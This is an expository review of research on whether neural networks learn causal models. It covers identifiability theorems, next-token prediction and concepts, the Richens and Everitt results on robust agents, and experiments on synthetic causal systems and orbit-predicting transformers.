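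Additional information can make the factors identifiable. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) use pairs of images in which some factors have changed and others haven't, such as two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm. The learner needs to know how many factors changed, but not which ones. If only the disc's position changes between two images, one of the true coordinates changes but both of the rotated ones do, so the pair is evidence for the true coordinates. The proof also requires that different factor values produce different images, that the images change smoothly with those values, and that across two pairs, each factor has some chance of being the only one that stays fixed in both. The learner then recovers the factors, though possibly in a different order and on different scales. The method worked reliably on five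 sets of images, although the researchers say that the proof's conditions may not hold for them.

They describe each pair as the result of an intervention on a random subset of the factors. This method therefore works by adding information about interventions, which single, passively collected images lack. Human labels are another option. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analyse what different kinds of supervision guarantee in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, including labels for some of the factors, pairs known to share a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor.

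*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* relies on an extra observed variable, such as the time of a recording, that changes how the factors are distributed. If this variable only shifts the averages of factors that follow a bell curve, a rotation of them remains undetectable. If it changes their spreads at different rates, a rotation becomes detectable, and one can find the true axes. The proof assumes that the factors can be worked out from the observations, which the paper notes is impossible when the observations are discrete. Text is discrete, so a guarantee for language models needs a different proof.

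### Text that reports experiments

Unlike the records of X and Y, ordinary text describes interventions, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte point out. Suppose some training sentences read "we set X to 1, and then Y was", followed by the result. If X causes Y, the best probability for Y = 1 is 0.8. A network that uses 0.5, as if Y caused X, gets an extra penalty of about 0.19 per such sentence. Because the two causal models now produce different text, training favours the right one.

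This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which rules out answering questions about interventions only when the data are purely observational. Here, the people who ran the experiments included information about interventions in the text.

But such text does not guarantee that a network learns the concept of causation. The penalty in the example depends on sentences about setting X, and a network can lower it by storing the result as a causal fact. Nothing forces it to use the same knowledge when a question describes the intervention in other words or concerns an experiment that nobody has reported. Reports also have to make clear that someone intervened. "Patients on the drug recovered more often" could describe a controlled trial or doctors' prescribing habits, and the drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows that a drug can appear helpful in one and harmful in the other.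 Training also rewards a network for predicting writers' mistakes.

Sentences about what would have happened are weaker evidence still. If a newspaper reports that a patient would have survived with earlier treatment, the writer inferred this from some causal model, since nobody observed the survival. A network trained on such sentences learns what people tend to infer. These inferences may well be good, especially where the mechanism is familiar, but no experiment could have checked the claim about that particular patient. Even an enormous amount of such text is therefore a record of human judgement about causes. Whether a network builds a usable causal model from text containing interventions has to be tested by experiment, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte did with a small transformer.

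### Concepts from next-token prediction

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that, under certain conditions, next-token prediction alone makes a language model approximately represent the concepts behind a text.

They begin with a model of how text arises. A set of hidden concepts takes some combination of values, or configuration, which we can call c. Each concept has a finite number of possible values, and the concepts may influence one another in any causal arrangement. The configuration then generates both the context x and the next token y, so that

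p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x),

where the sum runs over all configurations. Under this formula, the context affects the next token only through the concepts. The concepts therefore have to include everything relevant in the context, including grammar and spelling.

Next comes the network. Let f(x) be its final activations for the context, and g(y) the output weights for token y. The network makes the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Liu and colleagues assume ideal training, with enough data, a flexible enough network and successful optimisation, so that the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Comparing any token yⱼ with a fixed token y₀ then gives

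f(x)·(g(yⱼ) − g(y₀)) = log p(yⱼ | x) − log p(y₀ | x).

The diversity condition ensures that these equations determine f(x). If f(x) has n dimensions, there must be n + 1 tokens for which the n differences g(yⱼ) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. This condition is mild, since randomly initialised weights almost always satisfy it.

To bring in the concepts, Liu and colleagues use Bayes' rule. For any configuration c,

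log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y).

They average this over configurations, weighting each by p(c | y). The first term doesn't involve the context, and the second contains the probabilities of the concepts given the context. The third is the error, and three further conditions are meant to keep its effect small:

- Near-invertibility: the context and next token together almost settle which configuration produced them. The remaining uncertainty is ε.
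- A limit on total variation (a measure of how far apart two distributions are): the chosen tokens, taken on their own, must give nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. The difference has to shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
- Coverage: for a given context, switching from one chosen token to another changes the log probability of any configuration by at most δ.

As ε and δ approach zero, the result is

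f(x) ≈ A[log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b,

where c₁, c₂ and so on are all the possible configurations, and the matrix A and the vector b are the same for every context. In words, the activations are approximately a linear function of the log probabilities that an ideal reader would give to the concepts after reading the text. This would explain why simple linear probes can often read concepts from activations, and why adding a fixed vector to the activations can change a concept in the output.

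The theorem assumes that some set of concepts generates the text and relates the activations to that set, so it does not show that causation is one of the concepts. Many different sets would fit equally well. Suppose a text depends on two yes-or-no concepts, whether the pressure dropped and whether a storm came. We could replace the second with whether the two events matched, meaning that both happened or neither did. The same four configurations remain, with the same probabilities, so the theorem applies equally well to the new description. This is a discrete form of the problem with rotated factors.

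The number of configurations is also a difficulty. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion configurations, while a language model's activations typically have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The matrix A maps beliefs about all these configurations to far fewer dimensions, so very different beliefs can give identical activations. The formula for A shows that a single concept affects the activations only if some of the chosen tokens are evidence about it. In the records of X and Y, the direction of causation has no effect on any token's probability, so neither an ideal reader nor an ideally trained network would learn anything about it from the records.

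The coverage condition may be too strong to be useful. By Bayes' rule, it requires the odds between two of the chosen tokens to be nearly the same under every configuration, and therefore after every context. Since these odds determine the activations f(x), the activations would hardly vary between texts, provided the output weights stay fixed. As δ approaches zero, the error in the formula would disappear, but so would most of the variation the formula was meant to explain. Liu and colleagues describe the condition as applying to the configurations relevant to a given text, which could avoid this problem, but their formal statement covers all configurations.

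The paper's experiments add a little separate support for the theorem. In simulations with known concepts, a linear classifier recovered the concepts more accurately when there were more observed variables, as one would expect from the theorem. The experiments on real language models used pairs of texts, based on a dataset of word analogies, that differed in only one of 27 concepts. For each concept, they compared the average difference in activations with the weights of a linear classifier. In the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models, the two pointed in similar directions when they came from the same concept and mostly did not when they came from different ones. But each classifier was trained on the same pairs used to calculate the differences, and the weights of a classifier that separates two groups often point roughly from one group to the other anyway. The results are consistent with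 the theorem but don't test its assumptions about how text arises, and word analogies are much narrower than a general concept of causation.

### Whether different learners converge on the same concepts

Training might push nearly all networks towards the same concepts, even if it doesn't guarantee that each one will learn them. The AI researcher John Wentworth has proposed a version of this idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the world makes some summaries much more useful than others, so a wide range of learners, including people and neural networks, will use them. Air pressure is a plausible example, because one number summarises the motion of countless molecules for almost every purpose.

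*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two learners that predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. It proves that if the first learner's variable can still be recovered when any one observation is missing, and the second learner's variable accounts for all the dependence between the observations, then the first variable must be a function of the second. For example, if a town has a hundred barometers, any 99 readings are enough to estimate the pressure very accurately, so a learner whose hidden variable explains why all the readings agree must in effect include the pressure in that variable. The theorem makes it less surprising that learners share concepts such as pressure. It doesn't cover variables that show up in only one observation, and learners that share a variable may still disagree about what it causes.

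There is also a mathematical reason for language models to resemble each other. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2021) shows that if two networks give identical probabilities and meet the diversity condition, one network's final activations are a linear transformation of the other's. This follows from the equation for f(x) above, because both networks must match the same log odds. Real networks, however, only come close to each other's probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is not enough, because two models can both be near the best possible penalty, by the usual measure, and still have very different representations.

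In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some train on images and others on text. They tested this on captioned images by measuring how often the images that a vision model represents as most similar have captions that a language model also represents as most similar. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1. The researchers left open whether that score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or large remaining differences.

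Under this theory, an idealised class of learners would converge on a representation in which the similarity between two events equals log[P(A, B)/(P(A)P(B))]. This measures how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance. Swapping A and B doesn't change this quantity. For X = 1 and Y = 1 in the table, it is log(0.4/0.25), or about 0.47, whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Networks could therefore converge completely, in the theory's sense, without containing any information about the direction of causation.

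Later tests have given mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to translate one text model's representations into another's without examples of matching pairs. The translation worked well across models with different designs and training data, which would be hard to explain if their representations shared no structure. But all these models processed text written by people, so the shared structure could come from human language as easily as from the world.

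Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. To correct for this, the researchers compared each score with those obtained after shuffling the items. Most of the convergence in the overall shape of the representations then disappeared, but networks still agreed to a significant degree about which items are each other's neighbours. Such agreement may mean that a photograph of a storm and a description of one have similar neighbours. A low barometer reading would probably be among them, because it so often accompanies a storm.

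## What good performance under change forces an agent to learn

A network can predict passively collected records without learning which way causation runs, but it might have to learn this to perform well after the world changes. For example, it might need to know the direction of causation to keep forecasting storms well once people start moving barometer needles by hand.

Conant and Ashby published a theorem in 1970 under the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the theorem is much weaker than the slogan. It shows only that some best regulator chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state, and this function could pick the same action in every state. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned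 a causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to achieve some outcome, such as a doctor or a network that classifies images.

### The decision task

One of their examples is a doctor who decides whether to give a patient a pain drug. The patient may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither, and the doctor can't observe which. Giving the drug is worth the relief it brings minus a fixed cost, and withholding it is worth zero. The paper leaves these amounts as symbols. For illustration, let the cost be 4 points and the relief as follows:

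| Patient has | Relief | Relief minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| neither disease | 1 | −3 |
| Y only | 6 | +2 |
| X only | 9 | +5 |
| both | 10 | +6 |

Suppose also that the diseases occur as often as X and Y in the earlier table, so each affects half the patients and 80% of patients have both or neither. The drug is then worth 1.9 points on average, and a doctor does as well as possible by giving it to everyone. This is true whether X causes Y or Y causes X, so the doctor doesn't need to know which.

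Now the hospital cures disease X in every patient before the doctor sees them, which is written do(X = 0). If X causes Y, only 20% of these patients have Y, and the drug is worth −2 points on average. If Y causes X, half still have Y, and the drug is worth −0.5 points on average. An agent's regret is how far its average result falls below the best possible one. A doctor who kept giving everyone the drug would have a regret of 2 points if X causes Y, and 0.5 points if Y causes X.

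Richens and Everitt treat a distribution shift as an intervention of this kind. They use "local" interventions, which change a variable based only on its own value, for example by fixing it, adding a constant or reversing it. One can define such a change without knowing the causal diagram, whereas a change like "make Y depend on X" makes no sense if Y causes X. They also allow mixtures, which apply one intervention to some cases and another to the rest.

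Their Theorem 1 covers an agent with zero regret under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all decision tasks, the agent's decisions determine the causal arrows and probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility, which is the quantity the agent tries to maximise. Theorem 2 allows a regret of up to δ. The decisions then determine an approximate model, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, Theorem 3 shows that a causal model is enough to calculate the best decision after any shift, and that a slightly inaccurate model leads to only a small regret.

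### Finding the point where the decision switches

The proof gives a procedure for working out the causal model from the agent's decisions. In the example, an investigator starts with do(X = 0), after which the best decision is to withhold the drug. The investigator then looks for an intervention that makes giving the drug the best decision. Setting X to 0 and Y to 1 does this, because the drug is worth +2 to a patient who has only Y.

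Next, the investigator mixes the two. A fraction q of patients get do(X = 0), and the rest get do(X = 0, Y = 1). If E is the average value of the drug after do(X = 0), its average value in the mixture is

qE + 2(1 − q).

This is a straight line in q. It is positive when q = 0 and negative when q = 1, so it crosses zero exactly once, and an agent with no regret switches from giving the drug to withholding it at that point. By asking for the agent's decision at many values of q, the investigator can find the switch. Solving for E gives

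E = 2(1 − 1/q).

If the agent switches at q = 0.5, then E is −2. E also equals 2p − 3(1 − p), where p is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)), so the investigator can conclude that p is 0.2. If the agent switches at 0.8 instead, E is −0.5 and p is 0.5.

The same method, starting from do(X = 1), gives the probability of Y when everyone has X. If that probability is 0.8, X affects Y, because setting X to 0 gave 0.2. If both probabilities are 0.5, X doesn't affect Y, and the investigator can check in the same way whether Y affects X. With more variables, the investigator fixes all but one, so that the remaining variable depends only on its direct causes. The procedure starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works backwards.

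At q = 0.6, a doctor with no regret has to withhold the drug if X causes Y and give it if Y causes X. A doctor who has learned only from records of ordinary patients can't be sure of getting this right. Richens and Everitt conclude more generally that adapting a trained model to new conditions can involve a hidden causal discovery problem. The limits on what observations show about causes therefore also limit how well an agent can perform.

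The investigator learns less from an imperfect agent. If the doctor may lose up to 0.2 points on average, the switch can come anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55 when X causes Y, and p could be anything from 0.11 to 0.27. When Y causes X, the corresponding range for p is 0.44 to 0.55, so the investigator can still tell the two cases apart. If the doctor may lose up to a full point, a switch at 0.5 is compatible with both cases. In general, the recovered diagram may leave out weak causal links but won't contain false ones.

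Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two variables. When the agent's regret could reach 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions, the procedure still found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were simulated by adding errors to the best decisions, so the result shows that the procedure tolerates mistakes but isn't evidence about trained networks.

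### What the assumptions cost

The theorems assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. The drug may relieve pain, for instance, but can't change who has which disease. This assumption holds for most classification tasks but not for most tasks in robotics and control, where the agent gets results by changing the state of the world. Richens and Everitt expected they could drop the assumption. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that affect the outcome through the environment.

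A more demanding assumption is that the variables include every common cause of any two of them, and that the agent can cope with shifts in all the variables. Suppose a gene causes both diseases and neither disease affects the other. The doctor would have to respond correctly to changes in how common the gene is, without ever observing it. If a doctor could cope only with changes in the diseases, the doctor's decisions would still show that neither causes the other, but the doctor might know nothing about the gene. The theorems also don't cover some kinds of change, such as a new variable or a new way of selecting which patients come to the hospital.

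The best decision in the task must also depend on the state of the environment. If the drug were free and always helped, the doctor could give it to everyone under every shift, and the investigator would learn nothing about the diseases from those decisions. "Almost all" also excludes subtler cases. If the drug helped patients with X equally whether or not they also had Y, the frequency of Y among them would never affect the decision, so the investigator couldn't recover it. Such exact ties have measure zero, like the exceptions to the causal hierarchy theorem. But people who design scoring rules often use equal values on purpose, so having measure zero doesn't mean these ties are rare in practice.

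In the theorems, the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever it needs to know here, it also needs to know when it isn't told the shift. A causal model is also useful in that harder case. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planning method that uses one to track both the current state and the shift that may have occurred.

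What the theorems show about a trained network depends heavily on how the agent adapts. Richens and Everitt focus mainly on agents that adapt without further training, using only what they already know and a description of the shift, but the theorems cover any way of arriving at the decisions. In their hospital example, the doctor could try the drug on random patients in each new ward and see what happens. The resulting decisions would still reveal the causal model, but the doctor would have learned the relevant facts after each shift and might have known nothing about them before. Therefore, unless a network's weights stay fixed and it gets no new data about outcomes, the theorems don't imply that its weights contain causal information.

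### Goals that take several steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and changes the agent's goal. Here, actions do affect the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and P is the probability that a given action in one state leads to another given state. These probabilities don't change over time, and the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

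A goal can be a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and its depth n is the number of steps. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The agent's failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. This limit must hold for every goal of depth n or less.

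Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy, meaning its choice of action for every goal and history, determines an estimate of each P. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose a robot has a button that opens a door with probability P. The robot can meet its goal in two ways. It can turn on a green light, then press the button 25 times and have the door open at most k times, or it can turn on a red light, then press the button 25 times and have the door open more than k times. The colour of the light shows which alternative the robot is pursuing, and a perfect robot pursues the more likely one. As k rises, the robot switches from red to green when k reaches the median number of openings, which is within one of 25P. Dividing that k by 25 gives an estimate of P. Each press involves two steps (getting to the button and getting the required result)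 and the light adds one, so the goal has a depth of 51.

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.10. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, has the same maximum error if it can handle longer goals, with a depth of 501.

The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. With P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0, the maximum error is about 0.02, twice the probability. In the door example, with 25 presses, the door has a 78% chance of staying shut throughout, so a perfect robot would choose green for every k, just as it would if the door never opened. With 100 presses, the door is more likely than not to open at least once, and the robot's choice at k = 0 changes. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions for fairly long goals without distinguishing a 1% risk from no risk, which matters if the rare event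 is an accident.

An agent that is perfect only at goals it must achieve with its next action doesn't need a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy puts no limit on any of the probabilities. The agent only has to pick the best action for each goal, and if every action had the same effects, any choice would be best, whatever the probabilities were. When the actions do differ, the agent still needs to know which is best, so it knows something about their effects. The result doesn't carry over directly to next-token prediction, because there a network has to output accurate probabilities, not just pick one option.

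The researchers tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered the probabilities fairly well. At a depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. But these agents had learned an explicit model of the environment and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be recovered from the behaviour of agents that have one, but it doesn't show whether an agent built without one would develop it.

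*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that need only do well on average and may choose their actions at random. It identifies the causal content as the probability of each next state given the current state and do(action), which belongs to Pearl's level of doing. Reaching the level of imagining requires further assumptions, both here and for the causal models that Richens and Everitt recover.

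An agent can know the effects of its own actions without having a full causal model. Suppose each state of the environment includes a barometer reading and the weather at that moment. An agent could predict perfectly how its actions change the two together without knowing whether either affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an environment that stays the same.

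### A model that behaviour determines

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This means anyone who knows all the agent's decisions can calculate whatever the model would imply about interventions. It doesn't follow that the agent contains anything that looks or works like a causal model.

The doctor could get every decision right with a card listing the points at which to switch, such as 0.5 for the mixture above. The card wouldn't include the fact that 20% of patients have Y after a cure for X. Finding that out would require the investigator's calculation, which combines the card with the values of relief and cost. If the hospital then asked whether to operate on these patients, the doctor couldn't look up the answer, even though the card contains all the information about the diseases needed to decide. By Theorem 3, someone could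 calculate good decisions about surgery from the causal model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent can.

A network would arguably do better than the card. The number of switching points grows quickly with the number of variables, so a network with limited space might do best by storing the causal model and calculating its decisions from it. This may well be right, but the argument is about inductive bias, and neither theorem proves it.

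Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses its world model, for example to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. But they say the model must be encoded in a capable agent's activations, because the activations produce the policy. This is true of the activations for all goals and situations taken together. In any single run, though, the network only has to produce one action for one goal, and its activations may contain no more than that action requires.

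Their result is still much stronger than the claim that one can interpret the agent as having a model. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had particular beliefs and were maximising expected utility. But as Richens and colleagues note, one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their method recovers the environment's true probabilities, within a known error. It is also the same for every agent, so the knowledge can't come from the method, as it might with a probe trained on labelled examples. Without this limit on the mapping from network to model, one could find almost any model in almost any network.

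*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* comes closer to a claim about what is inside the agent. In the earlier theorems, the agent receives the goal or the shift as an input, and the investigator recovers the model by varying that input. Here, the agent sees only its own history, so any information it needs about the world must be in its memory. That information might still be stored in a form as indirect as the doctor's card.

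### Showing that an agent is competent

Both theorems assume an agent that already performs well, and neither shows that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt say that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent can't learn the model if its data don't identify it.

It is also hard to show that an agent meets the conditions. To measure the doctor's regret after a shift, a tester has to know the best decision, which requires either the causal model or an experiment on the new ward. There are infinitely many mixtures of interventions, so good results on a hundred shifts don't prove that the agent will do well on the next. Testing the doctor at enough values of q to be confident of the switching point is, in effect, already a test of whether the doctor's decisions reflect the right probabilities. The theorems are more useful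 for predicting failure. If an agent's training data isn't enough to determine whether X causes Y, we can predict that some shifts may make the agent fail, without having to find those shifts first.

Even a doctor who passed every test would have shown only a causal model of one domain, consisting of two diseases and a drug. Someone with the general concept of causation could walk into an unfamiliar ward, suspect that one of two diseases was causing the other, and think of curing one to see what happened to the other. Neither theorem requires an agent to be able to do that.

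## Networks trained on data whose causal structure is known

The theorems about agents do not show what training produces. To find out, researchers need cases where they already know the correct causal model. Nobody has a complete causal model of the weather, or of everything people write about, so researchers invent small artificial systems. They write a system's equations, generate training data from them, and compare what the network has learned with the equations. They also decide exactly what the data leave out, which is very hard to do with a language model trained on much of the internet.

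### Four variables and 59,049 causal models

Butkus and Kriegeskorte built each of their artificial systems from four variables with numerical values:

- V₁ = w₁₁ + U₁
- V₂ = w₂₂ + w₁₂V₁ + U₂
- V₃ = w₃₃ + w₁₃V₁ + w₂₃V₂ + U₃
- V₄ = w₄₄ + w₁₄V₁ + w₂₄V₂ + w₃₄V₃ + U₄

The U terms are independent random noise. Each of the ten coefficients is −1, 0 or 1, and a 0 between two variables means they have no direct link. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems. An arbitrary four-letter code stands for each system in the training text.

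The text contains two kinds of string, each starting with a word for its type and then a system's code. A data string lists up to two interventions, such as setting V₃ to −1.5, and then the noisy values that the variables took. An inference string lists one or two observed values and up to two interventions, and then gives the average and standard deviation of what each variable would have been. Suppose V₂ = V₁ + U₂, and we observe V₁ = 2 and V₂ = 4.5. The noise U₂ must have been 2.5. If V₁ had been −2, V₂ would therefore have been 0.5, but a network that ignored the noise would output −2.

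The transformer trained on both data strings and strings with worked answers for 58,049 of the systems, but only on data strings for the other 1,000. Its estimates of the averages for these 1,000 systems were off by 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that gave the same typical answer every time. Its error on the other systems was 0.017, so the missing worked answers made no real difference. Since the network's answers have one decimal place, most of them must have been exactly right.

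Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude in the longer version of their paper, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, that the network can't have memorised these answers. In their view, it must have worked out the coefficients of the 1,000 systems from the data strings and applied a method it had learned from inference strings about other systems.

### Reading and changing the coefficients

They also trained linear probes to read each coefficient from the activations at the last letter of the code, and tested them on 1,000 systems not used to train the probes. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives the probes' accuracy at five of the network's twelve layers.

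| Layer | w₁₁ | w₁₂ | w₁₃ | w₁₄ | w₂₂ | w₂₃ | w₂₄ | w₃₃ | w₃₄ | w₄₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
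| 12 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The first layer holds nothing a linear probe can use, so the network builds up a description of each system as it processes the code. But the probes recover a patchy description. If their errors at layer 7 were independent, they would get all ten coefficients right for only about 1% of systems. Since the network's answers are nearly perfect, it must have much more information than the probes recover. Some of it may be in a form that a linear probe can't decode, or the network may work out some coefficients only after it reaches the question. The longer paper also uses small neural networks as probes, according to a thread by Butkus (2025).

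The short version gives one example as evidence that the network uses this description. The example is a question about a system in which V₁ doesn't affect V₂. The researchers adjusted the activations at layer 3 until the probe's output for w₁₂ changed from 0 to 1, and the network's answers changed to those that the altered equations imply. This match would be hard to get by accident. Still, the probe for w₁₂ is right only 40% of the time at layer 3, and one question about one coefficient can't show how often such edits work. According to Butkus, the longer paper has more quantitative results on this.

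### What the strings made easy

The training text demonstrated counterfactual reasoning, so the network did not have to work it out for itself. The text included ten inference strings for each of 58,049 systems in each of 300 passes, or about 174 million correctly worked answers. Each of the 1,000 held-out systems also differed in only one coefficient from 20 others, nearly all of which came with worked answers. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can apply a demonstrated method to another system of the same kind, not whether it would find the method from text that only described what happened.

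The variables also had the same causal order in all 59,049 systems, so V₁ could affect V₂ but V₂ could never affect V₁. The network had to learn this order from the text. With the order fixed and no hidden common causes, ordinary regression of each variable on the ones before it would find the coefficients, even from data without interventions. The task therefore didn't include the problem posed by the records of X and Y, which two opposite causal models fit equally well.

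The codes also helped by marking which strings were about the same system, whereas ordinary text rarely makes clear which passages describe the same mechanism. Butkus lists more complex causal structures and real language models as open questions, but the result is still strong evidence against the view that a network trained on prediction can only repeat causal claims from its training text.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

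*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them. Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that planets move in ellipses, but he couldn't explain why they do. Newton explained the ellipses with a force that is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

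They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

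Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained it a little further on new data, to see what else it had learned. When a network gets only a few new examples, it has to use its inductive bias to predict the rest. If it already represents masses, relative positions and velocities, which make up the state in Newton's theory, it should use them to predict quantities that depend on them.

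The researchers made 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of the state, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. Each copy should have made similar predictions for moments with nearly the same state. Instead, the copies often made different predictions for such moments and similar predictions for moments with very different states.

In the test with forces, Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned the network on the true force at 1% of the recorded moments in our solar system, and it predicted the other forces badly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and three of the five left out the distance. For comparison,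 the researchers used a simple method that received the true state and copied the force from the most similar labelled examples. The search found Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples.

That comparison shows that a learner with the right state can do the task, but a network that had learned Newton's mechanics might still fail, because it first had to extract the state from a list of positions. A planet's mass is especially difficult to infer, since it barely affects the planet's own orbit when the star is so much heavier. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two labelled forces from every test system, leaving only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the formula was still wrong, with the force falling exponentially with distance.

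I think the more important explanation is in the simulation itself.

The planets in the training data didn't pull on one another, and Vafa and colleagues computed each position by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. Kepler's geometry is therefore enough to predict every training sequence perfectly, so a network that also represented forces would not have had a lower penalty.

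The same thing happened with the board game Othello. A transformer trained on lists of moves almost always gave its highest probability to a legal move. But when the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the board was often wrong while the set of legal moves it implied was right. Two boards that allow the same moves have the same possible next tokens, so the training did little to reward telling them apart. The networks had still learned a lot about the board. After fine-tuning, the transformer correctly identified which colour had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without the earlier training.

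### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from particular design choices. One was the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with an unrelated list of numbers, so a network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe could read the coordinates from these lists only roughly (R² = 0.86). Without exact coordinates, a network can't calculate a planet's distance from the sun.

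Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers the coordinates as plain numbers. They added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up, and this version predicted orbits better than the one with bins. But it still didn't settle on forces. What it learned depended on how many earlier positions it could use:

| Positions available | Force, R² of probe | Shape of ellipse, R² of probe |
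|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, but a network given only two can't do this reliably and has to work from the planet's present position and velocity, as Newton's theory does. The networks given more positions made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, but they had less accurate information about the force.

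The difference would matter if something knocked a planet into a new orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would mix points from the old orbit with points from the new one. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions would predict correctly again two steps after the knock.

This reply shows that an ordinary transformer can represent the force, but the researchers had to know something about the answer to get this result. They chose two positions because Newton's law needs only two. They also made the task easier by giving every system the same gravitational strength, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Because they relied on probes, their results don't show whether these networks would pass the fine-tuning test.

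### Hidden states, experiments and axioms

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, studied whether a small network learns variables that its training text never mentions. The text described a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. Each example gave the starting grid, the final grid and a program of six to ten actions, such as "move" or "turn right", that led from one to the other. It left out the grids in between, each of which results from the previous grid and the next action.

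Jin and Rinard trained a transformer on a million examples and then used probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each action. The most complex probe was right about 51% of the time for steps at which a training program could have ended, and 58% for earlier or later steps. To separate the network's knowledge from the probe's own learning, they repeated the procedure with the meanings of three actions switched around. The probe did almost as well, so only about 15 percentage points of its accuracy in the first case and 7 in the second could be credited to what the network had learned about the real meanings.

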